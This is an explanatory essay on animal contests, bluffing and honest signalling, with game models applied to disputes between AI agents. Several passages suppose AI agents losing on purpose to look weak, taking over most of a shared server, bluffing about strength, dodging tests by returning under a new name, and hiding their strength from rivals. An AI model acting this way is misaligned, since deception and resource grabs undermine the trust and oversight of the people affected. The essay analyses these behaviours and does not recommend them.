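For years, biologists took shorter contests between more unequal rivals as evidence of mutual assessment. In *The mismeasure of animal contests*, Taylor and Elwood (2003) showed that self-assessment can produce the same pattern. Suppose four animals of sizes 1 to 4 each fight all the others, and each gives up after 10 minutes per unit of its own size, whoever it is fighting. The smaller animal always loses, and fights last an average of 20 minutes between animals one size apart, 15 minutes between those two sizes apart, and 10 minutes between those three sizes apart.

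| Sizes of the rivals | Difference in size | Length of contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 10 minutes |

Contests average 20 minutes when the rivals differ in size by 1, 15 minutes when they differ by 2 and 10 minutes when they differ by 3. None of the animals is comparing itself with its rival, although the averages make it look that way. Larger differences go with shorter contests only because an animal that is much smaller than its rival is usually small, and small animals give up sooner.

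To fix this, Taylor and Elwood looked at the loser's size and the winner's size separately. In the example, each extra unit of loser size adds 10 minutes to the contest, and each extra unit of winner size adds 5 minutes on average, because bigger winners can beat bigger losers. If the animals were judging each other, contests would instead be shorter when the winner was bigger, because the loser would realise sooner that it was outmatched.

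Contests are shorter when the winner is bigger in the cumulative model, as in mutual assessment, because bigger winners inflict damage faster. Researchers distinguish the two models by staging contests between rivals of equal size.

| Model | Stronger loser | Stronger winner | Stronger pair of equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition, including the energetic version | Longer contest | Slightly longer, or no effect | Longer |
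| Cumulative assessment | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
| Sequential (mutual) assessment | Longer | Shorter | No effect |

Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017) write in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* that most earlier studies favouring mutual assessment used analyses that could not distinguish it from the other models. The better test is still far from decisive. Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023) point out in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* that researchers can rarely measure fighting ability directly, and that studies seldom provide more than anecdotal support for one class of models over another.

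Displays without physical contact avoid part of the difficulty, because they do too little damage for accumulated harm to explain who backs off. Benítez, Pappano and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate*, played recorded calls to 60 wild geladas, monkeys whose males compete for harems. Bachelors, who gain a harem by defeating its leader, approached the calls of weak males more than those of strong ones. Leaders looked longer towards the calls of strong males. The males' responses depended on both the caller's strength and whether they were bachelors or leaders themselves.

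### Costly fights and self-assessment

Mutual assessment should be most useful where fighting is most harmful, because a weaker animal that recognises its position can leave before it gets hurt. Massote and colleagues tested this idea with 80 effect sizes from 36 species, 40 for losers and 40 for winners. Each effect size measured how closely contest length correlated with a trait that helps animals win, such as body size. They classed a species' fights as harmful if rivals used weapons on each other, as they did in 22 species.

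The results contradicted the hypothesis. In species with demanding fights, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength made no consistent difference, as expected under self-assessment. Of the 14 species with less demanding contests, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

Massote and colleagues suggest that what an animal loses by giving up matters more than what it loses by fighting. A male fig wasp that loses a fight over the females inside a fig will rarely get another chance to breed, so it has little reason to retreat from a stronger rival, whereas a male damselfly that loses a mating site can find another. They also offer two simpler explanations. Animals may be unable to judge a rival while exchanging blows, or those with bigger weapons may also be better at withstanding blows. The study can't show which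 explanation is right, and an animal's weapons only roughly indicate how much it loses by fighting over its lifetime. Still, the first explanation agrees with Leimar and McNamara's conclusion, drawn from theory and from other species, that fights turn deadly when losers would have little chance of breeding later. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because only one can inherit the colony.

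Self-assessment is the average pattern among armed species, but some depart from it. Mantis shrimp fight over burrows with limbs that can strike dangerously hard, but in most fights they take turns hitting each other's armoured tailplates, a behaviour called telson sparring. Green and Patek (2018), in *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, staged 35 contests between randomly matched shrimp and 29 between shrimp of similar length. Random pairs finished sooner when the winner was heavier, which counts against pure self-assessment. In the size-matched pairs, contest length did not depend on the pair's average weight, which counts against cumulative assessment, although biologists disagree about whether that model predicts such a link.

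The order of events provided further evidence. The shrimp approached, then displayed or sniffed at each other, then sparred, and rarely went back to an earlier stage. Sparring made up 64% of behaviour in size-matched contests but 38% in randomly matched ones, as we would expect if close rivals need to test each other more to learn which is stronger. Green and Patek saw no obvious injuries from the strikes. In two size-matched contests the winner stabbed the loser, but only when the loser was already retreating.

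It is less clear what the sparring measures. Winners of size-matched fights struck more often than losers but no harder, so the blows may show endurance rather than force. The tailplates of heavier shrimp also absorb a larger share of a blow's energy, so a shrimp may be able to judge its rival's size by hitting it. The result also depends on which shrimp holds the burrow. In random pairs, an intruder had to be about half a gram heavier than the resident to have an even chance of winning, and the average competitor weighed only about one gram. A resident's victory is therefore weaker evidence of strength than an intruder's.

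### Practice and numbers

If judging a rival is a skill, animals should get better at it with practice. Camerlink and colleagues tested this with 316 young pigs. Each pig met a stranger in an arena at 10 weeks old and another at 13 weeks. In between, just over half lived in new groups, where they fought repeatedly, while the others stayed with their siblings. Among pairs of unequal weight, 39% settled the first contest without a fight. That share rose to 73% or 74% in the second contest, with almost no difference between pigs that had lived in new groups and pigs that had not.

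Taylor and Elwood's test only partly supports the idea that this reflects better judgement. The behaviour of inexperienced pigs fitted self-assessment. The behaviour of pigs with one earlier contest fitted mutual assessment, but only in the phase before any fighting. Pigs that had fought repeatedly in new groups behaved in line with self-assessment again, perhaps because gathering information about a series of aggressive strangers isn't worthwhile. The pigs were also three weeks older in the second contest, so age may explain some of the fall in fighting.

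Practice may also teach an animal its own strength. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 pairs of pigs that had play-fought often as piglets and 19 pairs that had done so less. The playful pairs fitted the self-assessment model, and the others fitted no model. The researchers suggest that play gives pigs an accurate idea of their own strength, although they did not control how much each piglet played.

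Groups have to judge numbers as well as individual strength. Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, analysed records of 633 encounters between groups of banded mongooses in Uganda over 21 years. They had expected mutual assessment. In the 253 encounters with good enough records, physical fighting was more likely when the losing group had more adult males. An increase of one standard deviation in that number raised the odds of fighting by about two thirds. The number of males in the winning group had no significant effect, and fighting tended to be more likely when that number was higher, whereas mutual assessment predicts that it would be less likely.

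Rayner and colleagues suggest that a group can learn its own strength with little effort over a long period, but would have to count its rivals in the middle of a conflict. AI agents that work in teams would have the same difficulty counting a rival's copies. The study's data are limited because the researchers recorded whether a contest became physical but not how long it lasted, and often could not tell which group had started the violence.

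### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents can hold small contests much more easily than animals can. Two agents could play hundreds of rounds of a trading game, or attack and defend copies of a server, with no risk of injury. Chance would then have little effect on the overall result if the rounds were independent, but they may not be. If one agent beats another sixteen times with the same trick, those wins may be little more evidence of its strength than a single win.

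A small contest can replace a large one only if ability in the first predicts ability in the second. Suppose the differences between agents follow bell curves in both contests, with a correlation of 0.8. Even if ability in the small contest were measured perfectly, the stronger side in it would be the weaker side in the large one about 20% of the time. The figure is 33% with a correlation of 0.5, and still 10% with 0.95. Playing more rounds reduces noise but not this error. To reduce it, the agents need a small contest that draws on the same abilities as the large one. A match between single copies, for example, doesn't test how many copies each side can run.

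The result is also misleading if either side holds back. In *Behavior and morphology combine to influence energy dissipation in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, Green (2024) notes that mantis shrimp strike smaller rivals with less speed and energy than larger ones. An AI agent may similarly use little compute in a contest for a trivial prize, or it may lose on purpose to look weak. A larger prize gives both sides more reason to try, but makes the measurement more expensive. The 100-point dispute needs no prize, because B gets a better offer from A by winning the small contest, whether B is strong or weak.

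AI agents may have more use for information about a rival's strength than animals do. A defeated stag usually leaves with nothing, so if he has no other chance to breed, he may fight on even when he knows he is weaker. Agents can settle instead if the prize can be divided. In the 100-point dispute, a B shown to be weak still gets 30 points by settling, more than the 20 it would get on average by fighting.

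## Bluffing: how much exaggeration survives in models and in animals

Suppose that in the 100-point dispute, B seizes 70 points, the fair share for a strong B, instead of waiting for A's offer as before. An AI agent could do this by taking over most of a shared server. A must then either let B keep the 70 points or fight for all 100. By seizing the points, B claims to be strong, so a weak B that does this is bluffing. Unlike cheap talk, this claim is risky because A may fight.

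### How often a weak agent should bluff

As before, a fight takes 10 points from each side, and strong and weak Bs are equally common. If B seizes nothing, it gets the low offer of 30.

| | A lets B keep 70 | A fights |
|---|---|---|
| B is strong | B gets 70, A gets 30 | B gets 60, A gets 20 |
| B is weak | B gets 70, A gets 30 | B gets 20, A gets 60 |

A strong B always tries to take the 70 points, since even a fight is worth 60 to it. Neither honesty nor bluffing can last as the rule for all weak Bs, because the better choice depends on how A responds. If weak Bs never bluffed, A would believe every claim and give in, so a weak B could get 70 points by bluffing instead of 30 by being honest. If they all bluffed, A would learn nothing from a claim. It would average 40 points by fighting and 30 by giving in, so it would always fight, and a bluffer would get 20 points instead of 30.

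In the stable outcome, weak Bs bluff just often enough that A does equally well by fighting or giving in, and A fights just often enough that a weak B does equally well by bluffing or not. If *s* is the probability that a claim comes from a strong B, fighting is worth 20*s* + 60(1 − *s*) = 60 − 40*s* to A. This equals the 30 points from giving in when *s* is 0.75, so three claims in four must be true. Since every strong B makes the claim, a third of weak Bs must bluff. If A fights a share *f* of claims, bluffing is worth 70(1 − *f*) + 20*f* = 70 − 50*f* to a weak B. This equals the 30 points from not bluffing when *f* is 0.8, so A fights 80% of claims.

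The claim still carries information. Hearing it raises A's estimate that B is strong from 50% to 75%, and a B that doesn't make it is certainly weak. But B makes the claim in two thirds of disputes and A fights in 80% of those, so 53% of disputes end in a fight, slightly more than when A made the offers.

Suppose that a bluffer loses a further 50 points if A fights it, perhaps through injury or a damaged reputation. Being fought then leaves a weak B with −30 points instead of 20, and bluffing is worth 70 − 100*f*. This equals 30 when *f* is 0.4, so A now fights only 40% of claims, and fights fall from 53% of disputes to 27%. Yet a third of weak Bs still bluff, because A's payoffs haven't changed and A is still indifferent only when a quarter of claims are false. If the penalty made bluffing any rarer, A would stop fighting, and weak Bs would again gain by bluffing.

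Heavier penalties therefore reduce testing but do not reduce lying. A challenges strong Bs' true claims less often, which raises their average from 62 points to 66. A still averages 43 points and a weak B 30.

This result depends on A deciding when to test and getting nothing from the penalty. If the bluffer's 50 points went to A, fighting a bluffer would earn A 110 points instead of 60. A would then fight unless at least eight claims in nine were true, and only one weak B in eight would bluff. If an outside inspector checked a fixed share of all claims, a large enough penalty could stop all bluffing, because the checks would continue even when A trusted every claim.

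### When everyone exaggerates

B's bluff is all or nothing, but an animal can exaggerate by degrees, such as by raising its fur a little or a lot. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) models how large such signals become over many generations. In the model, two males compete for a female in up to three stages: a display from a distance, low-intensity physical contact, and a fight. After the display and after contact, each male decides whether to escalate or yield, and the contest continues only if both escalate. If one yields, the other gets the female, and if both yield, they share the paternity of her offspring. In the standard version, the mating is worth 0.7 units of fitness, contact takes 0.3 from each male, and losing a fight takes 1.

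The model separates a male's actual fighting ability from the ability his rival perceives. Perceived ability is (1 + *S*) × *B*, where *B* is body size and *S* is the size of the signal. If the signal is honest, like an antler that also serves as a weapon, actual ability equals perceived ability. If it is dishonest, like raised fur, actual ability is *B*. A male of size 1.5 with a dishonest signal of 0.4 therefore looks as strong as a male of size 2.1 with no signal, but his actual ability is still 1.5.

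Males see only perceived ability during the display, and learn actual ability through contact. The probability that a male escalates after the display is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*</sup> × (rival's perceived ability / own perceived ability)<sup>*δ*</sup>)

Here *α* is the male's general willingness to escalate, which can evolve, and *δ* is how accurately males read the display. If *α* is 0 and *δ* is 1, a male that looks twice as strong as his rival escalates 67% of the time, and his rival 33%. A second formula of the same form gives the chance that a male goes from contact to a fight, but it uses actual ability instead of appearance.

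Both honest and dishonest signals evolved to be far larger than would be best if males never competed. Honest signals grew larger than dishonest ones because they help a male win fights as well as avoid them. Willingness to escalate hardly depended on whether signals were honest, since it mainly reflects how much a male gains from the mating and loses from contact and defeat.

Exaggeration on this scale need not deceive many rivals. In the standard version, signals vary by at most 10% either side of the average, while body size varies by up to 40%. If the average signal were 1, every male would look between 1.9 and 2.1 times as strong as he was, so bigger males would still usually look stronger than smaller ones. But a male without a signal would look only about half as strong as others of his size, so each male has to exaggerate because the others do.

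Rivals can't ignore the signal, because they perceive it only in combination with body size, which is informative. Dashtbali and colleagues give the example of Blanchard's cricket frogs, which judge rivals by the pitch of their calls even though pitch is only weakly related to fighting ability. Using a weak signal can still be worthwhile if no better one is available.

Dishonest signals grew largest when most contests ended at the display stage, before contact could expose them. As the harm from losing a fight increases, dishonest signals therefore first grow and then shrink. When the harm is low, males that make contact always go on to fight, so increasing it makes them avoid contact, and dishonest signals grow. Once the harm is high enough, however, males often back down after contact instead of fighting. Contact then becomes a fairly safe way to find out who is stronger, so males become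 more willing to try it and dishonest signals shrink.

The comparison between honest and dishonest signals assumes that both take the same resources to produce. Dashtbali and colleagues note that dishonest ones may often take fewer, which could favour more investment in them. The model also fixes in advance whether a signal is honest, so it can't show how often honest signals turn into dishonest ones.

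### Honest and cheating animals side by side

Biologists call a signal conventional if its meaning depends on how others respond to it rather than on what it takes to produce. In 1985 Magnus Enquist used a model to show that such signals can be honest even between rivals. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, asks when cheating can survive in that model.

Two animals want the same resource, and each knows only its own strength. Each chooses between two signals that take no effort and by convention mean "strong" and "weak". Honest strong animals signal "strong" and immediately attack any rival that does the same. Honest weak animals signal "weak", retreat from rivals that signal "strong", and fight those that signal "weak". A cheat is a weak animal that signals "strong". Honest weak animals retreat from it, but strong animals attack it before it can get away.

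Suppose the resource is worth 20 points, a fight between two weak animals takes 5 points from each, and half of all animals are weak. Against an honest weak rival, a weak animal that pretends to be strong gets 20 points, while an honest one averages 5 (half of 20, minus 5), so cheating gains 15. A strong rival lets an honest weak animal retreat unharmed but attacks a cheat. Since strong and weak rivals are equally common, nobody gains by cheating in an honest population if that attack takes more than 15 points from the cheat.

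If the attack takes only 12 points, cheats spread, but they do less well as they become more common. When two cheats meet, both back off. If each then has an even chance of getting the resource, a cheat averages 10 points against another cheat, where an honest weak animal would get nothing. Cheating gains 15 points against honest weak rivals and 10 against cheats. When 60% of weak animals cheat, the average gain falls to 12, which equals the points the attack takes, so cheating and honesty do equally well and both persist. A rival faces the same odds whether 60% of weak animals always cheat or every weak animal cheats 60% of the time.

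In this example, honest and cheating weak animals coexist if a strong animal's attack takes between 10 and 15 points. Számadó's earlier models assumed that two cheats that both back off do worse than they do here, which widens the range to between 5 and 15. That assumption became part of a dispute over whether such mixtures of honesty and cheating evolve. Helgesen and colleagues had argued in 2013 that they do not when a simulation allows every possible strategy and uses different payoffs.

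Számadó reran the simulations with all 36 distinct strategies and both sets of payoffs. Honest and mixed populations both evolved, though mixed ones were less common with Helgesen's payoffs. Most populations that began with a random mixture of strategies ended up with no meaningful signals, while those that began with eight selected strategies often developed honest or partly honest ones. With the fighting costs that Helgesen and colleagues had used, signalling rarely evolved from either starting point. Számadó replies that real signals arise from cues that were already informative, such as the first movement of an attack, rather than from random behaviour. The simulations show that honesty and cheating can coexist, but not that they usually do.

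Song sparrows are a possible example. Their quiet "soft song" takes almost no effort but reliably predicts an attack, and listeners keep it honest by retaliating. Even so, some less aggressive sparrows overuse threats, and some aggressive ones underuse them.

### Why partial honesty may evolve more easily

Full honesty can be hard to reach even when it would be stable. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) compares full with partial honesty in a model of a child asking a parent for food. The child is either needy or healthy and can send a signal at some cost to itself. The parent wants to feed only a needy child, but a healthy child wants the food too. If the signal is costly enough, only needy children send it, the outcome defenders of the handicap principle emphasise.

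When children lose less by signalling, a "hybrid" outcome is possible, which follows the same logic as the 100-point game. Needy children always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the parent responds to only some signals. If a healthy child gains 0.5 from the food, after allowing for its interest in its parent's welfare, and loses 0.1 by signalling, the parent must respond to one signal in five, so that the child's average gain from signalling equals its loss. The less a child loses by signalling, the less often the parent responds.

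Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 games with random payoffs, starting each game from 1,000 random populations. Partial honesty evolved from many more starting populations than full honesty did. In almost half of the games where full honesty was possible, hardly any starting populations reached it. When a child could choose between a signal that reduced its fitness a lot and one that reduced it a little, partial honesty was again far more likely to evolve. It evolved most often when the signal reduced fitness by a small amount that was not close to zero.

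Parents and children share genes, and the parent wants a needy child to have the food. Rivals have no such common interest, so the exact frequencies don't apply to contests. But the simulations still weaken the assumption that evolution removes lies whenever an honest outcome exists.

### Deer that all sound bigger than they are

Red deer stags all exaggerate their size when they roar, but their roars still rank them correctly. A longer vocal tract has lower resonances, called formants, and larger animals usually have longer tracts. Stags lengthen the tract as they roar by pulling the larynx down towards the breastbone. *Roaring High and Low*, a study of Iberian deer, cites evidence that in Scottish red deer the formants still reliably indicate body size when the tract is fully extended. Fallow bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52% with each groan, according to *Intrasexual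 selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, and their lowest formants also remain an accurate cue to size. The larynx can't go below the breastbone, so a small male can't lower his formants as far as a large one can.

Other males respond to the part of the roar that indicates size. In playback experiments, stags responded more strongly to roars with lower formants, which indicate larger rivals. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?* describes a similar experiment that varied only pitch. Pitch made no detectable difference to how the stags called or approached, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight effect.

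The facial markings of paper wasps have no such anatomical limit. More aggressive *Polistes dominula* females have a broken black pattern on the face, while less aggressive ones have a single mark or none. Researchers can turn a less aggressive wasp into a bluffer by altering the pattern. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* draws on studies suggesting that other wasps keep the markings reliable by punishing bluffers. If so, the penalty comes from rivals, as in Enquist's model, and not from producing the mark.

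The evidence on wasps is mixed, however. *Benefits of insect colours*, a review, cites studies in which the markings predicted which females became dominant, but other researchers have repeatedly challenged these results. *Sexy Faces in a Male Paper Wasp* (de Souza, Mourão Júnior and colleagues, 2014) found no link between dominance and facial colour, abdominal spots or body size in males of a related species, *Polistes simillimus*, although females preferred males with more black on their faces and bigger spots.

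### Soft shrimps and hollow threats

Mantis shrimps, which judge rivals by sparring, also provide one of the best-known cases of bluffing. A newly moulted shrimp has a soft shell for several days and can't hurt a hard-shelled rival during that time. In 1983 Steger and Caldwell tested how such shrimps defend their burrows against hard-shelled intruders. Mykietiak (2010) reports in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009* that newly moulted residents spread their striking limbs in a threat display in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19 and tended to attack instead. When the bluff failed, the newly moulted residents always fled.

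Intruders may heed threats, even though soft-shelled shrimps threaten much more readily, because few residents are soft at any one time. Suppose one resident in ten has just moulted, and soft and hard residents each threaten as often as they did in the experiment. About 9% of all residents would then be soft and threatening, and 19% would be hard and threatening. Two threats in three would still come from a shrimp that can do serious damage, so ignoring a threat would usually be dangerous.

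The biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps in Panama and found that both the strongest and the weakest animals threaten. Threats from newly moulted shrimps often drove opponents away, even though these shrimps would have died in a fight. Adams and the mathematician Michael Mesterton-Gibbons then built a model in which this pattern of threats from the strongest and the weakest is stable.

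An experiment on another species supports the idea that the display itself deters intruders. In *Multimodal signals*, Franklin, Marshall and Lewis (2016) covered the ultraviolet-reflecting spots that mantis shrimps reveal when they spread their limbs. Among the 30 pairs that interacted, intruders were aggressive more often when the resident's spots reflected no ultraviolet. Colour may also carry some honest information, since *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* cites a finding that shrimps with darker spots have more effective weapons.

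### Claws that look stronger than they are

A male fiddler crab that loses his large claw grows a new one of similar size, but lighter and more slender. *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits* (Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell, 2008) measured how hard 48 original claws and 38 regrown ones could close in the Australian species *Uca mjoebergi*. Regrown claws were weaker, even after allowing for their size. Males with large original claws for their body size also had stronger grips, but relative claw size did not predict grip strength among males with regrown claws. Earlier work had found that rivals cannot tell the two kinds of claw apart.

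The researchers then caught males, released them away from their burrows, and watched each one fight a male that held a burrow.

| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights won by the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Residents with regrown claws clearly did worse, but intruders with regrown claws did not. An intruder can choose which resident to challenge and leave if the resident resists. A resident has to stay and fight or lose the burrow, so he can't control when a rival tests his claw. In contests between AI agents, a bluff should likewise last longer if the bluffer can choose its opponents.

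*Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, a summary of the research, reports that only about 7% of males in the study population were cheats with regrown claws. This figure depends on how many crabs lose a claw as well as on how well bluffing works, because a crab does not regrow a weak claw as a strategy each time it meets a rival.

The reasons the claws are weak are fairly clear. *Building a dishonest signal* reports that in a related species, *Uca vomeris*, regrown claws have less muscle for their size, produce less force from the same amount of muscle, and have poorer leverage. Original claws also trade off strength against display. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* (Swanson, George and colleagues, 2013) compared 21 species and found that those with longer or broader claws for the claw's weight tended to have weaker grips. The correlations were about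 −0.7 after correcting for body size and evolutionary relationships.

Exaggerating strength seems to be normal among male slender crayfish. Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007), in *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish (Cherax dispar)*, measured the claws of 32 males and then matched them in a tournament. Males with larger claws were more dominant, but claw strength had no effect on dominance. Male claw muscle also produced only about half as much force for its thickness as female muscle, which suggests that males invest more in size than in strength.

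Most encounters between the crayfish ended without a fight. In ten physical fights between males of similar size, the winners had stronger claws. This is consistent with Dashtbali and colleagues' prediction that dishonest signals are common where most contests end at the display stage, although data from one species aren't enough to test it.

### How a textbook example weakened

A badge of status is a patch of colour that shows an animal's rank or fighting ability. For decades, the standard example was the black bib of the male house sparrow. Small studies had suggested that males with bigger bibs dominated others, and an early meta-analysis of nine studies supported this.

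Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, using 13 published studies and six unpublished data sets. The average relationship between bib size and dominance was 0.23 on a scale close to an ordinary correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.45. Bib size would then account for only about 5% of the variation in dominance. The relationship was about 0.4 in published studies but −0.09 in unpublished data, which is indistinguishable from zero. Published results had also weakened over time. Journals and researchers had probably favoured striking findings, although some of the unpublished data came from projects that had never tested the idea.

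A broader claim has also been challenged. In 2024 Ruckman and colleagues combined 74 studies of colour and aggression in many kinds of animal. They concluded that badges of status best explained the link between the two, and reported almost no real variation between results. Sánchez‐Tójar and D'Amelio (2026), in *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status*, found errors in the analysis, including a missing pair of brackets in the computer code. Their corrected analysis of 54 species gave an average correlation of 0.22. They then rechecked 11 of the 74 studies and found problems in eight. Correcting these lowered the average to 0.19.

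The average is still statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is little help in predicting the result for any particular species. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true result would probably fall, runs from −0.67 to 1.05. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the interval covers anything from a strong negative relationship to a perfect positive one. Results that studies reported directly as correlations averaged almost exactly zero, whereas those converted from test statistics with no plus or minus sign averaged up to 0.36, perhaps because they were recorded as positive by default.

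Sánchez‐Tójar and D'Amelio argue that the original search missed much of the relevant work, including all 13 published sparrow studies, but covered domestic dogs and animals that cannot see. They declare a competing project on the same subject. They conclude that nobody yet knows how general badges of status are, but they don't claim that badges don't exist. The studies also measured aggression, which may reflect resolve as much as strength.

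A partly honest signal should correlate with strength more closely than this. In the 100-point game, where a third of weak Bs bluff, the correlation between being strong and seizing 70 points is 0.71. Errors in measuring colour and behaviour would lower the observed correlation, but probably not from 0.7 to 0.2 on their own. In many species, colour may not signal strength at all.

### What makes bluffs rare or common

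In the 100-point game, how often agents bluff depends on the cost of testing, the penalty for bluffing and the share of weak agents. Each row after the first changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

| Version of the game | Weak Bs that bluff | Claims that are false | Claims that A fights | Disputes that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% | 80% | 53% |
| Bluffer loses 50 more if A fights | 33% | 25% | 40% | 27% |
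| Fighting takes 5 points from A | 14% | 12.5% | 80% | 46% |
| Fighting takes 15 points from A | 60% | 37.5% | 80% | 64% |
| 80% of Bs are weak | 8% | 25% | 80% | 21% |
| 20% of Bs are weak | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The number of points A loses by testing a claim determines what share of claims are false. Halving that loss from 10 points to 5 halves the share, because A is then willing to fight even when it thinks only one claim in eight is false. Bluffing should therefore be common where testing is dangerous, as it is for an intruder facing a mantis shrimp that may have a hard shell.

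When few Bs are weak, all the weak ones can bluff safely, because claims are true often enough that A never fights. Newly moulted shrimp are in this position, and crabs with a regrown claw probably are too. When most Bs are weak, each weak one must bluff less often, or A would stop believing claims. In Enquist's model, by contrast, a larger share of weak animals makes cheating more tempting, because strong rivals punish cheats and a cheat meets fewer of them. If 80% of animals were weak in the earlier example, an attack by a strong rival would have to take 60 points from a cheat, instead of 15, to keep everyone honest. The effect of having more weak animals therefore depends on whether any rival can expose a bluff or only a strong one.

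AI agents may be able to test each other without fighting. Suppose A can spend 1 point on a test that reveals B's strength, and then settle on fair terms. If a weak B that fails the test also loses 10 points, only 1 in 39 weak Bs will bluff, and A tests 80% of claims. With no penalty, a weak B that fails still gets its fair share, which is 30 points, so it has nothing to lose by bluffing, and A has to test every claim to remove the incentive to bluff. An agent that can fail a test and return under a new name also has little to lose.

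## Hiding strength: when an agent gains by looking weak

A strong agent, unlike a weak one that bluffs, can gain from being underestimated if its rival would use the truth to prepare. In the 100-point dispute described so far, a strong B would prove its strength if it could and take 70 points. That changes if A can act on the proof, for example by fixing its software, buying more compute or finding an ally.

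### When a strong B hides

Suppose a strong B has a 70% chance of winning against an unprepared A, but only a chance *p* once A has prepared. If B reveals its strength, A prepares, and the two agree on a fair split given the new odds, which gives B 100*p* points. If B hides its strength, A offers only 30 points. B refuses and fights an unprepared A, which is worth 70 − 10 = 60 points to B. B therefore gains by hiding whenever *p* is below 0.6.

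The threshold depends on how much B loses by fighting. If a fight took 30 points from B instead of 10, B would hide only if A's preparation would push B's chance of winning below 40%. A weak B would accept 30 points, so a refusal shows A that B is strong. Hiding therefore works only if B can attack before A has time to respond.

A might also prepare as a precaution. Suppose preparing takes *k* points from A, cuts a strong B's chance of winning to 50% and makes no difference against a weak B. If A knew that B was strong, preparing would raise A's share of the settlement from 30 points to 50, so A would prepare if *k* was below 20. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 45 points to A if it doesn't prepare and 55 − *k* if it does, so A prepares only if *k* is below 10. When *k* is between 10 and 20, a strong B gains by hiding its strength, because A would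 prepare if it knew B was strong but not if it was unsure.

Checkable evidence doesn't prevent these fights, because B chooses not to show it. With *k* at 15, hiding leads to a fight in which B gets 60 points and A gets 20. Both would be 10 points better off if B revealed its strength, A stayed unprepared and they settled at 70 and 30. But A has a commitment problem. Once it knew B's strength, it could gain 5 points by preparing anyway, so B can't rely on a promise not to and keeps its strength private.

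### Feigned weakness before a war

In late 1950, American officials judged that China probably would not fight to stop United Nations forces from taking North Korea, partly because they saw none of the preparations that a serious intervention would need. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. In fact, over 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the border, marching on mountain roads and hiding from aircraft by day. They defeated the UN offensive that began on 24 November.

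The economist Thomas Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, since a visible army might have stopped the advance without a war. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that China wanted to look strong while it might still deter the Americans, but weak if deterrence failed, because UN aircraft could have destroyed an exposed army before it reached the battlefield.

In Slantchev's model, the side with private information makes a demand, and the other side accepts or fights. If it fights, it first decides whether to prepare. Let *s* and *s*′ be a strong B's chances of winning against an unprepared and a prepared A, let *w* and *w*′ be the same chances for a weak B, and let *k* be what preparing takes from A, as a share of the prize. A prepares if it thinks the probability that B is strong is above

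*q*\* = (*k* − (*w* − *w*′)) / ((*s* − *s*′) − (*w* − *w*′))

Suppose preparing takes 15 points from A and cuts a strong B's chance from 70% to 45% and a weak B's from 30% to 25%. Then *q*\* is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5. If A initially thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong, then in one outcome of the model two thirds of strong Bs make the same modest demand as weak ones.

| | Modest demand | High demand |
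|---|---|---|
| Points B demands | 60 | 70 |
| Which Bs make it | All weak Bs and two thirds of strong Bs | One third of strong Bs |
| A's belief that B is strong | 50% | 100% |
| A's response | Accepts | Prepares and fights 29% of the time, otherwise accepts |
| Strong B's average | 60 | 60 |

A strong B that makes the high demand sometimes gets 70 points and sometimes fights a prepared A, which is worth only 35 points to B. The modest demand brings less than 70 but carries no risk, so the two demands are equally good for B.

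A larger reward for deception makes deception rarer. If A's preparation cut a strong B's chance of winning to 40% instead of 45%, B would gain more by keeping A unprepared. But A would also gain more by preparing, and would prepare once it thought the chance that B was strong exceeded 40%. The share of strong Bs that feign weakness would therefore fall from 67% to 44%. Slantchev shows that this relationship holds generally in the model.

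These feints end in a settlement, but the one in Korea ended in war, which Slantchev's basic model can also produce. If the modest settlement is bad enough, a strong side may make the modest demand hoping its rival will reject it and fight unprepared. This kind of feint disappears in a second version of the model, where both sides choose how much effort to put into the fight and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Slantchev suspects that the feint disappears because of this formula for winning, but the explanation of Korea is still less secure than that of feints that end peacefully.

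In the second version, a strong side does gain more from a fight when its rival underestimates it. Suppose A and a strong B are equally efficient at turning resources into effort, while a weak B is a tenth as efficient. If they fight over 100 points and A knows that B is strong, B gets 25 points on average after subtracting its effort. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong B gets 44, because A puts in less than half as much effort.

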